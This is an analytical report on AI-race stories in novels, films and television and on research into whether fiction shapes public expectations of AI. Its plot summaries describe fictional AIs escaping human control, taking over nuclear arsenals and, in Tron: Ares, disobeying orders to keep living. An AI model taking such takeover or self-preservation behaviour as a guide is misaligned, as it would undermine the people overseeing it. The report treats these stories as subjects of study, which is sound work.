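# AI Races in Science Fiction and Their Influence on What People Expect of AI

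## How a story can change what people expect of AI

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build or control advanced AI first. A race story is a work of fiction whose plot is about such a competition. Novelists and film-makers have long produced race stories. More recently, AI researchers and forecasters have written scenarios, which are detailed stories, with dates, of how AI may develop, offered as forecasts or warnings. Researchers disagree about whether these stories and scenarios influence the public, political leaders or the people who build AI, and in which direction. Their arguments rely on older ideas about how fiction affects people.

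The best-known AI stories are about robot uprisings rather than races. In *The Terminator* (1984), for example, the danger comes from a machine that develops its own aims and turns on people. In a race story, the danger also comes from the rivalry between the builders. Each side fears that the other will finish first, so each cuts its testing and takes risks it would not take alone. The prize is often a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Whoever owns one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Unlike an uprising story, a race story still works if the machine is perfectly obedient, because its owner could use it against others.

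Almost all the research on fiction's influence is about AI and robot films in general, or about stories on subjects such as murder, smoking and war. Its findings can't always safely be applied to stories about AI races.

### Imagining, expecting and favouring

Suppose a woman watches a film in which an American company and a Chinese company race to build a superintelligence. The American company is a few weeks behind, so it skips its last safety tests. It wins, then loses control of what it built.

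Before the film, the viewer knew "AI race" as a phrase from the news. Now she can describe one from start to finish, including the leaked memo, the cancelled tests and the phone call to the president. The film has changed what she can imagine, but it may not have changed what she expects to happen, since she may find the plot absurd. If she comes away thinking that real companies probably would skip tests under that sort of pressure, her expectations have changed too.

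Her attitude, meaning whether she favours or opposes something such as AI development or its regulation, is a separate matter. Once she has concluded that a race is on, she might favour a treaty that slows both sides. She could equally favour more money for the American company, so that it wins without cutting corners. Because the same expectation can support opposite policies, a survey showing that people expect a race is weak evidence of what they want.

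In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), two researchers in Budapest, distinguish imagining a future from expecting it. Imagination concerns which futures a person has the narrative material to describe, and expectation concerns how probable the person thinks those futures are. Their interviews with students support this distinction, because most of the students could readily describe machine takeovers but did not expect them. A story may also affect one attitude but not another. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, with no sign that it lowered their trust in politics.

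Still, a story that people know is imaginary can change what they expect. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that history has very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so both experts and citizens turn to films for examples. If that is right, a vivid film could raise the woman's estimate of the danger even though she never believed the plot.

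### The routes from story to belief

Psychologists have done the most work on narrative transportation, which means absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) described it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. A reader in that state argues back less, partly because they temporarily can't recall facts that contradict the story, and partly because stopping to dispute a claim would spoil the experience. The events come to resemble things the reader has lived through. The reader also grows attached to the characters, whose beliefs then carry more weight. This account draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes effort, which an absorbed reader does not make.

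In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, participants read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. They then completed a 15-item questionnaire measuring how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. This alone is weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because people who already agree with a story may become absorbed more easily. In one later study, people who believed in good luck became more absorbed in an advertisement about a lottery win. In the fourth experiment, 258 participants read a story about a boy and a dog on an ice island. To reduce absorption, Green and Brock told some of them to look for language too hard for a fourth-grader. Those readers became less absorbed, and their beliefs moved away from the story's. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally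 made no difference.

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, reports that readers mostly adopt a story's general claims, not the details of its fictional world. The woman in the example may well come to believe that whichever company is in second place will cut its testing, though she will not believe that the fictional company exists. The review also cites work in which readers were more likely to accept claims that drive a plot than claims that are incidental to it, a difference that lasted at least two weeks. Rivalry drives the plot of a race story, so audiences should retain its claims about rivalry, if results from other subjects carry over to AI.

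The evidence for transportation's influence has limits. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 76 articles in which people who were more absorbed in a story showed beliefs, attitudes and behaviour more consistent with it, but most studies measure the effect immediately or soon after the story ends. Stories are also not reliably more persuasive than plain information. In one meta-analysis, statistical evidence had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

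Cultivation is the gradual shaping of beliefs through years of repeated exposure to similar media content. George Gerbner and four colleagues, who developed the idea, explain their method in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Each year, coders go through a week of American television drama and record recurring patterns. The researchers turn those patterns into survey questions about the real world, each with one answer that matches the world of television. They then compare the answers of heavy and light viewers from the same demographic group and attribute any remaining gap to television.

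Gerbner's group focused on the total flow of television and gave little weight to any single programme or genre. Later researchers have applied cultivation theory to individual genres, including science fiction. Even in this looser form, the theory suggests that a single film can absorb an audience but cannot cultivate its expectations, which is a problem for anyone who worries about race stories or places hope in them. If most AI films are about machines that rebel, decades of watching them should lead audiences to expect a rebellion, and fewer people would expect a race.

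Priming and framing don't require absorption in a story or years of exposure. In *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing*, Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke treat both as widely studied influences of the news media. Priming brings an idea to mind just before a question, which may change the answer. If a pollster rings the woman an hour after the film and asks about AI safety, the cancelled tests will be on her mind. Framing presents an issue in terms that stress one aspect of it, such as rivalry or danger. She might answer differently depending on whether the pollster asks if America should slow down "while China catches up" or "until the technology is safe". She need not have learned anything in either case, and the effect may be gone a week later. Drezner thinks film references both prime people and frame the issue in arguments about AI, a point he takes from the political scientists Charli Carpenter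 and Kevin Young.

In *Synthetic experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave (2017) set out to explain how novels could affect foreign policy. A synthetic experience is a mental construct that people build from a story and later use much as they would use a memory or something from a textbook. Unlike transportation, which happens during the story, a synthetic experience remains afterward and can inform decisions. It can even displace facts, because a story can make unprecedented events look natural. That would matter a good deal for superintelligence, because people making the first decisions about it would have no real memory to compare with the film.

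Daniel and Musgrave's main case does not involve AI. Ronald Reagan read *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's novel about a non-nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, to prepare for the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. In an extract in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018), they write that the novel helped persuade Reagan that American conventional strength made nuclear weapons unnecessary and even dangerous. Reagan also recommended the book to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions.

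This is good evidence that a president took a novel seriously, but much weaker evidence that the novel changed policy, since Reagan might have reached the same view without it. In Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues' *Popular Culture Matters* (2019), a symposium on the theory, the foreign policy scholar Valerie Hudson argues that factual errors traceable to fiction and public admissions of influence seem inadequate as evidence, because any one person remembers so many stories. Daniel and Musgrave themselves accept that the influence of any given text is probably slight in aggregate. The psychology is also unsettled. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) says that no theory explained how people keep fact and fiction apart in memory, and proposes a framework to address this.

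Lastly, people use fiction as shorthand. Someone says "like *The Matrix*" and lets the listener fill in the rest. Vicsek and Pinter, borrowing from earlier media research, treat films used this way as a resource. Hudson adds that the listener has to know the film. In 2003 the Pentagon held a special showing of *The Battle of Algiers* because so few officers had heard of it.

Race stories do badly by that test. People who have never seen *The Terminator* know what it stands for, and it is hard to name a race story that is nearly as famous. A speaker who wants a quick way to evoke a race will probably say "Manhattan Project", which comes from history rather than fiction. Shorthand can also serve a purely social purpose. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter suggests that science-fiction metaphors calm heated policy arguments and make opponents feel that they belong to the same nerdy club. A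 senator or founder mentioning a film is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the film changed anyone's mind.

### Why a correlation does not show influence

Many studies of fiction and AI are surveys that compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. Even if the frequent viewers are keener on AI, simple arithmetic shows that the films may not be the reason.

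Regular viewers of science fiction can be more likely than other people to support AI development even if watching has no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 500 young and 500 old people, 70% of the young and 30% of the old support AI development, whether or not they watch science fiction. Regular viewers make up 80% of the young and 20% of the old, which is 400 young people and 100 old people. Of these 500 viewers, 310 (62%) support AI development, compared with 190 (38%) of the other 500 people. The 24-point gap arises because most of the viewers are young and most of the others are old.

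Competent researchers remove this gap by comparing people of similar age, but they cannot do the same for traits that nobody measured, such as a childhood love of gadgets. Nor does the comparison help if people choose films about AI because they already like AI.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also understate fiction's influence. Vicsek and Pinter note that images from AI films reach people who have never watched them, through memes, stock photos and everyday talk. If both groups have picked up the same idea, the comparison will show little difference even where fiction has shaped both.

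Gerbner's group called the question of whether the viewing or the outlook comes first "misleading and irrelevant". They argued that people are born into a world full of television, and that watching it both shapes their outlook and is part of it. That seems a fair description of growing up with television, but it doesn't help predict whether a film about an AI race, released next year, would raise support for a treaty.

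Showing that a film changes what people expect of AI requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to watch it or something else, so that on average the two groups differ only in what they watched. But a typical experiment tests one story on one afternoon, which reveals little about the effect of a lifetime of stories. Nobody can run such an experiment on presidents or the founders of AI companies at the moment of decision, so the evidence about them comes from memoirs, interviews and observation. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter complains that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely explore it with observational data.

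### Four views of fiction's influence

The most common criticism is that fiction's simplified and mostly frightening pictures of AI give the public a false idea of what is coming and draw attention away from nearer problems. Others see fiction as a warning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, an essay by Harms, who wrote a novel about China and advanced AI, cites the security review that Reagan ordered after watching *WarGames* in 1983. Still others argue that race stories help cause the race by creating a self-fulfilling expectation, as when a government starts racing because it is sure that its rival already has. Sceptics reply that fiction changes few minds, since most people can tell a film from a forecast. Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no difference to public support for a campaign to ban them.

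## AI races in novels, films and television

The two films that people mention most when they argue about fiction and AI contain hardly any race. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future briefly explains how the war began. An American contractor, Cyberdyne, built a computer network called Skynet to run the country's defences. Skynet became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The film mentions America's foreign enemy only in passing. No Soviet laboratory is building its own Skynet, and nobody at Cyberdyne skips a test for fear of coming second. In the 1991 sequel, the heroes warn the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, and he helps them blow up his laboratory. This prevents the war, at least until the next sequel, because nobody else has the technology. If a rival had been a few months behind, his sacrifice would have achieved very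 little.

*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which about a fifth of American missile crews fail to turn their keys. The military replaces them with a computer. A teenage hacker, who thinks he has broken into a games company, starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War", and the computer prepares to launch real missiles. It stops only after simulating every possible nuclear war and finding that nobody wins any of them. The film's arms race is nuclear, and the Soviet Union has no thinking machine. The film is about whether a country should let a computer decide when to fire. A country can answer that question for itself, but in an AI race, what one side can safely do depends on what the other side is doing.

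### Races between states

The clearest early race story is *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. The United States seals a computer, Colossus, inside a mountain and gives it sole command of the country's nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has left no way in, because Soviet saboteurs could use any entrance built for American engineers. Soon after Forbin switches it on, Colossus reports that another system exists. The Soviet Union has secretly built its own, called Guardian.

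The machines ask for a link and begin exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. In the film, when the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil complex before the leaders give in. The superpowers finally cooperate and secretly try to disable their own warheads, but Colossus notices and detonates some in their silos. The joined machines then offer humanity a choice between peace under their rule and death.

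In *Colossus*, rivalry leads the characters to give up the off switch for a military reason. If one side can turn its defences off, the other side might find a way to turn them off too, so each side has a reason to build something that nobody can stop. The story is a better argument about races than most of its successors because its characters act for a sensible reason and are neither careless nor in a great hurry.

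Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) starts from a similar premise. The Cold War turns into a third world war too complicated for people to run, so the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an enormous computer to run it. The computers become conscious and merge into a single machine that calls itself AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. They cannot stop AM, and the narrator's only victory is to help the other four die. The race takes up a few lines of backstory, and readers are more likely to remember the torture.

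*Peace on Earth*, which the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem finished in 1984, is the only one of these stories in which the rivals begin with an agreement. The great powers sign a treaty that moves all weapons development to the Moon. Each country gets a zone there in proportion to its territory on Earth, and automatic factories design and build its weapons. Deterrence survives, since any country could bring its weapons back to Earth in a war. But the machines need more and more autonomy to spy on neighbouring zones and defend their own, and they start fighting each other. After the Moon goes silent and several expeditions fail, the powers send Ijon Tichy, the hapless hero of many Lem stories, to find out what has happened. He returns with his brain split in two and moon dust on his clothes. The weapons have evolved into this dust, which destroys Earth's technology and the information stored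 in it.

In *Peace on Earth*, the treaty disarms the Earth but fails because it moves the race to a place where nobody can watch it, which is a fair objection to any agreement that lacks inspections. No superintelligence takes over, and no country wins. It is less clear how far Lem intended that objection. The Polish critic Wojciech Orliński thinks the plot reflected Lem's worries about the politics of the time, and traces it to an earlier Lem piece, a review of an imaginary book on the weapons of the twenty-first century. Lem denied that he had written political fiction and said he had wanted to explore two minds developing in one brain. Another critic, Jerzy Jarzębski, points out that several of Lem's other novels end with a similar loss of information, so the ending may owe as much to Lem's habits as to the arms race.

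Like Lem's novel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), a well-known Chinese film about AI, comes from outside the English-speaking world. It contains no AI race. The Sun is dying, and the world's governments join forces to push the Earth out of the solar system with giant engines. They also ban research on uploading human minds. One engineer breaks the ban to bring back his dead daughter, not to beat a rival. The powerful computer he uses is later revealed to have helped cause earlier disasters. The film therefore shows an AI escaping human control and a ban failing without any competition between builders, though one blockbuster can't represent a whole national literature.

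The most widely seen race between states is probably the one in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). President Biden watched the first. The Entity, an AI that began as an American cyber-weapon, has escaped and can alter any digital record. The major powers compete for a two-part key to a sunken Russian submarine that holds the Entity's original code. Whoever gets the code could control the Entity and, through it, what everyone in the world believes. Every government therefore wants to capture the Entity, and only the agent Ethan Hunt, who disobeys his own government, wants to destroy it.

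In the second film, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. The American president's advisers urge her to strike the other nuclear powers before it controls their missiles, but she refuses and takes her own weapons offline. Hunt's team then traps the Entity on a small drive, which Hunt keeps. The president's decision is unusual in this group of stories because a head of state with every reason to fear the other side chooses restraint, and the world survives. The race is for control of a machine that already exists, so no laboratory in the films has to choose between speed and testing. Critics have also found the machine dull, and Stat Significant's statistical essay *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* complains that the Entity had a master plan and nothing else.

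### Races that involve companies

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) follows a race over several years. After the attacks of September 11, the programmer Harold Finch builds a surveillance system, the Machine, that predicts terrorist attacks for the government. Officials drop a competing project, Samaritan, once Finch delivers the Machine. Years later a private company, Decima Technologies, steals Samaritan and wants access to the government's surveillance feeds to run it. The company's head secretly sets up a terrorist group, whose violence frightens officials into switching Samaritan on.

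Finch, who builds the Machine in *Person of Interest*, is one of the few builders in fiction who suffer for being careful. He is right about nearly everything, but his caution almost makes him lose. He destroyed dozens of early versions of the Machine, including one that tried to kill him, and he made the surviving version erase its memory every night. Its rival, Samaritan, has no such limits and soon has the upper hand. Before Samaritan goes online, the Machine directs Finch's team to a congressman whose death would prevent the launch. They refuse to kill him, and people they love die in the war that follows. At the end Finch releases a virus that damages both systems, and a copy of the Machine survives.

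*Tron: Ares* (2025) depicts a simpler race between two technology companies, ENCOM and Dillinger Systems. Both can print digital creations into the physical world, but whatever they print falls apart after 29 minutes, and both want a lost piece of code that would make the creations last. Dillinger's chief executive wants to sell AI soldiers to the military, while ENCOM's wants to make food and medicine. The Dillinger soldier Ares stops obeying because he wants to go on living. His replacement takes literally an order to get the code by any means, and kills the mother of Dillinger's chief executive. ENCOM wins, and the results are good. No character asks whether anyone should have the code, and the only danger is that the wrong company will get it first.

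### *Artificial*, a race story about real people

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* dramatises the early history of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. It begins in 2003, when Ilya Sutskever, a young mathematician, walks into the office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Sutskever believes he will live to see artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. The two sell their start-up to Google, but Hinton wants to be sure the technology is safe and Sutskever wants to go faster. Sam Altman and Elon Musk recruit Sutskever to found OpenAI. According to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, Musk leaves because OpenAI's slow progress may let its competitors get there first. Altman then raises money, signs a deal with Microsoft and releases ChatGPT while ignoring warning signs. In 2023 Sutskever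 persuades the board to dismiss Altman, but Altman returns within days.

Reviewers agree that *Artificial* is about sacrificing safety and ethics to be first. People who worry about AI races usually describe this trade, but it is surprisingly rare in the other stories. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* describes Altman and Musk as sacrificing ethics in their drive to be first. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) says that Altman bets everything on speed over safety and that sceptics such as Hinton have a point.

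*Artificial* is still a borderline case. Its events are real, though compressed and embellished, and Altman has said that he doesn't expect historical accuracy. This mix of fact and invention may not weaken the film's influence much, if Green and Brock's findings on fact and fiction apply here. The more serious doubt is whether the plot is about a race at all. Most of the drama takes place inside one company, among people who are nominally on the same side, and the competitors matter mainly as a reason to hurry. The official synopsis, quoted in ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' official trailer* (2026), uses the word "race" for Silicon Valley figures rushing to join the scientists, then describes a battle over who should control the technology.

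Amazon MGM Studios paid for the film's production, which cost about $40 million, then dropped it in June 2026, when it was nearly finished. Screen Daily notes that this came several months after Amazon, the studio's parent company, closed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon said only that another studio would serve the film better. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassing a business partner, or it may have dropped the film because of problems with the production. *'Artificial'* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, cites a *Vulture* report that the film had gone over budget, needed reshoots and come out darker than the original script. Netflix, A24 and Focus Features, which had no comparable stake in OpenAI, also turned it down. Neon, an independent distributor, took the worldwide rights without paying anything in advance.

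*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. Neon plans to open it in a few American cinemas on Christmas Day and in many more on 8 January 2027, and it reaches the United Kingdom and Ireland on 22 January. Almost nobody outside the festivals has seen it yet, so any claim about its effect on the public is a guess.

Critics have mostly liked *Artificial*. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, called it despairing but also exhilarating. Eastern Eye collected early reactions, one of which called it the most urgently relevant film of our time. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was much less favorable, complaining that the script reduces Sutskever to a function of the plot. It predicted that the film would win praise anyway because nearly everyone already agrees that AI could destroy humanity.

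That prediction matters for the film's influence as well as its reviews. If most of the audience already believes that reckless companies are building something dangerous, *Artificial* will change few minds. The Daily Beast's reviewer admired the film but thought its attack on these men too familiar to enlighten anyone. And if ScreenAnarchy is right that Sutskever is barely a person, viewers may not grow attached to him, and the film may persuade fewer of the undecided than its subject would suggest. Andrew Garfield, who stars as Altman, told a talk show that he stopped using ChatGPT soon after filming ended, but he had spent months surrounded by warnings about AI, while viewers get only two hours of them.

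### How the races compare

| Story | Who races, and for what | What the rivalry costs | Who ends up in control | Can anyone stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | The US and the Soviet Union, for a defence computer no enemy can disable | The off switch | The two computers, joined | No. The superpowers try together and fail |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | The US, the Soviet Union and China, for a computer that can run a world war | Human command of the war | The merged computers | No |
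| *Peace on Earth* | The great powers, for better automatic weapons | Any knowledge of what the weapons are becoming | Nobody | A treaty stops the race on Earth, and it continues on the Moon |
| The last two Mission: Impossible films | The major powers, for control of an escaped AI | The chance to destroy it early | Hunt, who keeps it on a drive | Yes, if one agent disobeys orders |
| *Person of Interest* | A lone programmer and a private company, for the government's surveillance feeds | Limits on what the AI may do, and many lives | The programmer's AI | One system can be destroyed, but the other remains |
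| *Tron: Ares* | Two companies, for code that makes digital creations last | Control over the AI soldiers | The kinder company | Nobody suggests it |
| *Artificial* | OpenAI and its competitors, for artificial general intelligence | Caution, and the company's founding ideals | Altman | The board tries and fails |

The Cold War stories and the recent ones teach nearly opposite lessons. In Jones, Ellison and Lem, winning is worthless because the rival machines join up or turn into something nobody owns, and the countries that built them all lose. In *Tron: Ares* and *Person of Interest*, and to some extent in the Mission: Impossible films, a good outcome depends on the right person winning. Taken seriously, the older stories give people a reason to support a treaty, while *Tron: Ares* gives them a reason to back whichever company seems to have the best intentions. It therefore makes little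 sense to ask how "race stories" in general affect public opinion.

Of these stories, only *Artificial* is mainly about builders who neglect safety to save time, although Finch's caution in *Person of Interest* raises the same choice. In the others, the builders lose the ability to switch off or oversee their machines, or they lose their nerve, and working more slowly would not have prevented most of these failures. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* deal with the trade-off between speed and safety far more directly.

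Agreements to stop an AI race turn out badly in these stories. Lem's treaty works in theory but ends in disaster, and the superpowers in *Colossus* begin to cooperate only after they have lost. Fiction does contain successful bans on thinking machines. The people of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) outlaw machinery for fear of what it will become, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels are set long after a revolt against intelligent machines made building one a capital crime. In both cases a whole society gives up the machines and has no rival waiting to take advantage. None of the seven stories in the table has two competitors who agree to slow down, check on each other and succeed. Such a plot would be hard to make exciting, which probably explains its absence better than writers' beliefs do. Still, someone who learned about AI races only from fiction would see many of them go wrong and none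 end by agreement.

### How common race stories are

Seven stories chosen because they fit can't show what most audiences see. *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, which Andrew Maynard published in Future of Being Human in 2026, covers 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot. They come from 31 countries and are in 21 languages. Maynard sorted them by the kind of future they depict. About 32% were dystopian, 22% depicted a future much like the present with AI added, and 12% depicted gradual improvement. The remaining third fell into five other categories. The share of dystopian films has declined over time, and American films were the least dystopian among those from the five countries or regions compared.

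Maynard worked with Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by Anthropic, and described it as a "not-always-reliable research assistant". Maynard directed the work and checked each step, and Claude produced most of the charts. The list of films and the method are public. Maynard says the result isn't yet up to the standard of a published study and that another person might sort the films differently. The count also gives a blockbuster the same weight as a film almost nobody saw.

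The 32% figure depends heavily on how Maynard defines "dystopian". In his scheme, a film is dystopian only if people still drive events in a world that has become much worse. Films in which AI defeats, displaces or wipes out humanity go into a separate category, "supersession". Most people would surely call the end of humanity dystopian, so 32% understates how many AI films are grim. The finding that most films are not purely dystopian may well hold under a broader definition, but it would be less striking.

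A bigger gap for this report is that none of the count's categories concerns a race. Maynard recorded what kind of future each film depicts and whether its AI comes across as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex. A race can lead to almost any of these futures. *Colossus* would probably count as supersession or dystopia. In the Mission: Impossible films the world ends up roughly as it began, and *Tron: Ares* ends with improvements in food and medicine. The totals therefore don't show whether races appear in two of the 169 films or in fifty.

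Other counts have the same gap. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched a large film database for robots and artificial intelligence and found 113 films. They ran 565 pages of plot summaries through software that groups texts by their vocabulary, and named the six resulting groups support, antagonist, relationship, production, rule and institution. They then reduced these to four pictures of AI, according to whether it is an individual or a system and whether it is for or against humanity. None of the four covers rivalry between the people who build AI. Stat Significant trained a model to go through more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia, but used it to find AI characters and measure how often they are villains.

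Summaries are a poor place to look for AI races because they can leave them out. Ellison covers his race in a few lines, and a short synopsis would mention the torture but not the Chinese computer. The competitors hardly appear in *Artificial*, and a summary might mention only the boardroom. To count races properly, people would need to watch the films and note whether anyone in them is trying to build or seize an AI before someone else does. Maynard's public list would be a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out novels and television series, where several of the best race stories are.

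## The case that fiction misleads the public about AI

A thriller needs an enemy, a turning point and a small cast, but real harm from AI may involve none of these. A company might train a system on poor data, give it a badly chosen goal or release it too early, and hundreds of employees might share the blame. Such harm is hard to dramatize, so screenwriters give the machine a grudge, have it suddenly become conscious and put a lone genius in charge of it. Critics of AI fiction worry that audiences then overlook carelessness because they are watching for malice and for an unmistakable awakening that may never happen.

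Much of this case appears in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with a Cambridge research centre after four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report traces misleading portrayals to the film business as well as to writers. AI usually looks human on screen because actors need bodies to play. Conflict holds an audience better than a world where nothing goes wrong. Studios prefer films that resemble earlier hits, which helps explain why the *Terminator* series has lasted since 1984. British journalists in a hurry illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator robot. In Japan, by contrast, the most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a blue robot cat.

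The Royal Society thought false fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things and the public to refuse useful technology. False hopes could also do damage. In 1954 the head of America's atomic energy agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics of nuclear power were still quoting it decades later.

But to show that films mislead people, a critic has to know what AI will do. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. That estimate now looks too long. Someone who expected human-like AI sooner because of *The Terminator* had a bad reason but may have been closer to the truth.

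### Generalising from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks the real problem is that people treat fiction as evidence. He first called this "generalizing from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*. In his full argument, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he writes that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

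Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, which distorts what they depict. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Yudkowsky thinks allowing for such distortions isn't enough, because a forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to pick one, even if the characters don't know what it is. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword and a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar.

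He then asks why anyone is discussing *The Matrix* at all. A detailed scenario is one of a huge number of possible futures. Each bit of information halves the number that remain, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one future from 2<sup>100</sup>, or about a million trillion trillion. Someone with 98 bits of evidence would have only four futures left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few futures that deserve attention, and very little to choose among them. A person who starts by asking whether AI will put us all in capsules is considering a future picked by a scriptwriter, without first gathering the evidence needed to single it out.

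The choice of question also affects the rest of the conversation. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war between people and machines, so people ask who would win instead of what other kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on how the first ones are built. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss AI races in the essay, but his point applies to them, because someone picturing a war between humans and machines is probably not thinking about the competition among humans to build the machines.

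A film can mislead people who know it is fiction. Viewers of the *Terminator* series didn't expect a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, the date it gives for one. Yudkowsky thinks people still treat a film as a precedent, as though its events had happened on another planet. He admits to doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware before he noticed that they were arguing about a fictional person.

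The logic is hard to fault, because an invented event isn't evidence that similar events will happen. It is less clear how often people treat fiction as evidence. Yudkowsky relies on his own conversations, and someone who mentions *The Terminator* to an AI researcher may only be making small talk. Fiction can also suggest an argument that people then check for themselves. A viewer of *Colossus* can work out, without treating the film as evidence, whether rival states would have a reason to remove an off switch.

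### The same complaint from opposite sides

James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, thinks fears of AI catastrophe are nonsense and blames them partly on films. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he argues that films made after 1945, such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, left people with a lasting belief that uncontrolled science threatens humanity. He also blames the internet and a loss of faith in democratic governments. He thinks the resulting fear could lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt the poor most. But Lewis accepts that nuclear war could have been an existential catastrophe, which makes *Dr. Strangelove* an odd example of a misleading film.

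People who campaign against AI risk have their own complaint about science fiction. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* (2024) that every early article about its work on AI had a Terminator in it. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film.

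Yudkowsky thinks films make the danger from AI look too manageable, because the heroes get a long war that they can win, while Lewis thinks films make people see a danger that isn't there. Films could mislead different people in different directions, but blaming films is also a convenient way to explain why other people disagree. The British researcher Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Vicsek and Pinter discuss, calls this the "sci-fi alibi". In her research on biotechnology, most people did not take films as a simple guide to the future.

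### What the British public expected

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the United Kingdom. Respondents reported which of eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, they had come across in the media or in conversation. They then used ten-point scales to rate how they felt about each idea and how likely they thought it was. The table counts only the three highest or three lowest scores, so it leaves out people who gave scores in the middle.

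| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Become preferable to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
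| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

These answers give only modest support to the idea that films mislead people. Respondents were anxious, and only two of the eight ideas excited more people than they worried. But the idea that most people thought likely was that AI would make life easier, a more hopeful prospect than the one in *The Terminator*. None of the eight ideas describes an AI race. The nearest is military power, which more people thought likely than computers overtaking us, even though fewer had heard of it.

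The survey did not ask where people had got their ideas. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues think is partly due to films, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The researchers accept that the item about jobs and relationships overlapped with the one about human company, which may have confused the answers. The results reflect opinion in 2019, years before most people had used a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to opinion now.

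In a survey by Cave and colleagues, about 62% of respondents did not think they could influence how AI develops. Some said the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others said companies and politicians never listened. The researchers suggest studying whether portrayals of AI research contribute to this feeling of powerlessness, but their survey can't show that they do.

### Do film dangers distract from present ones?

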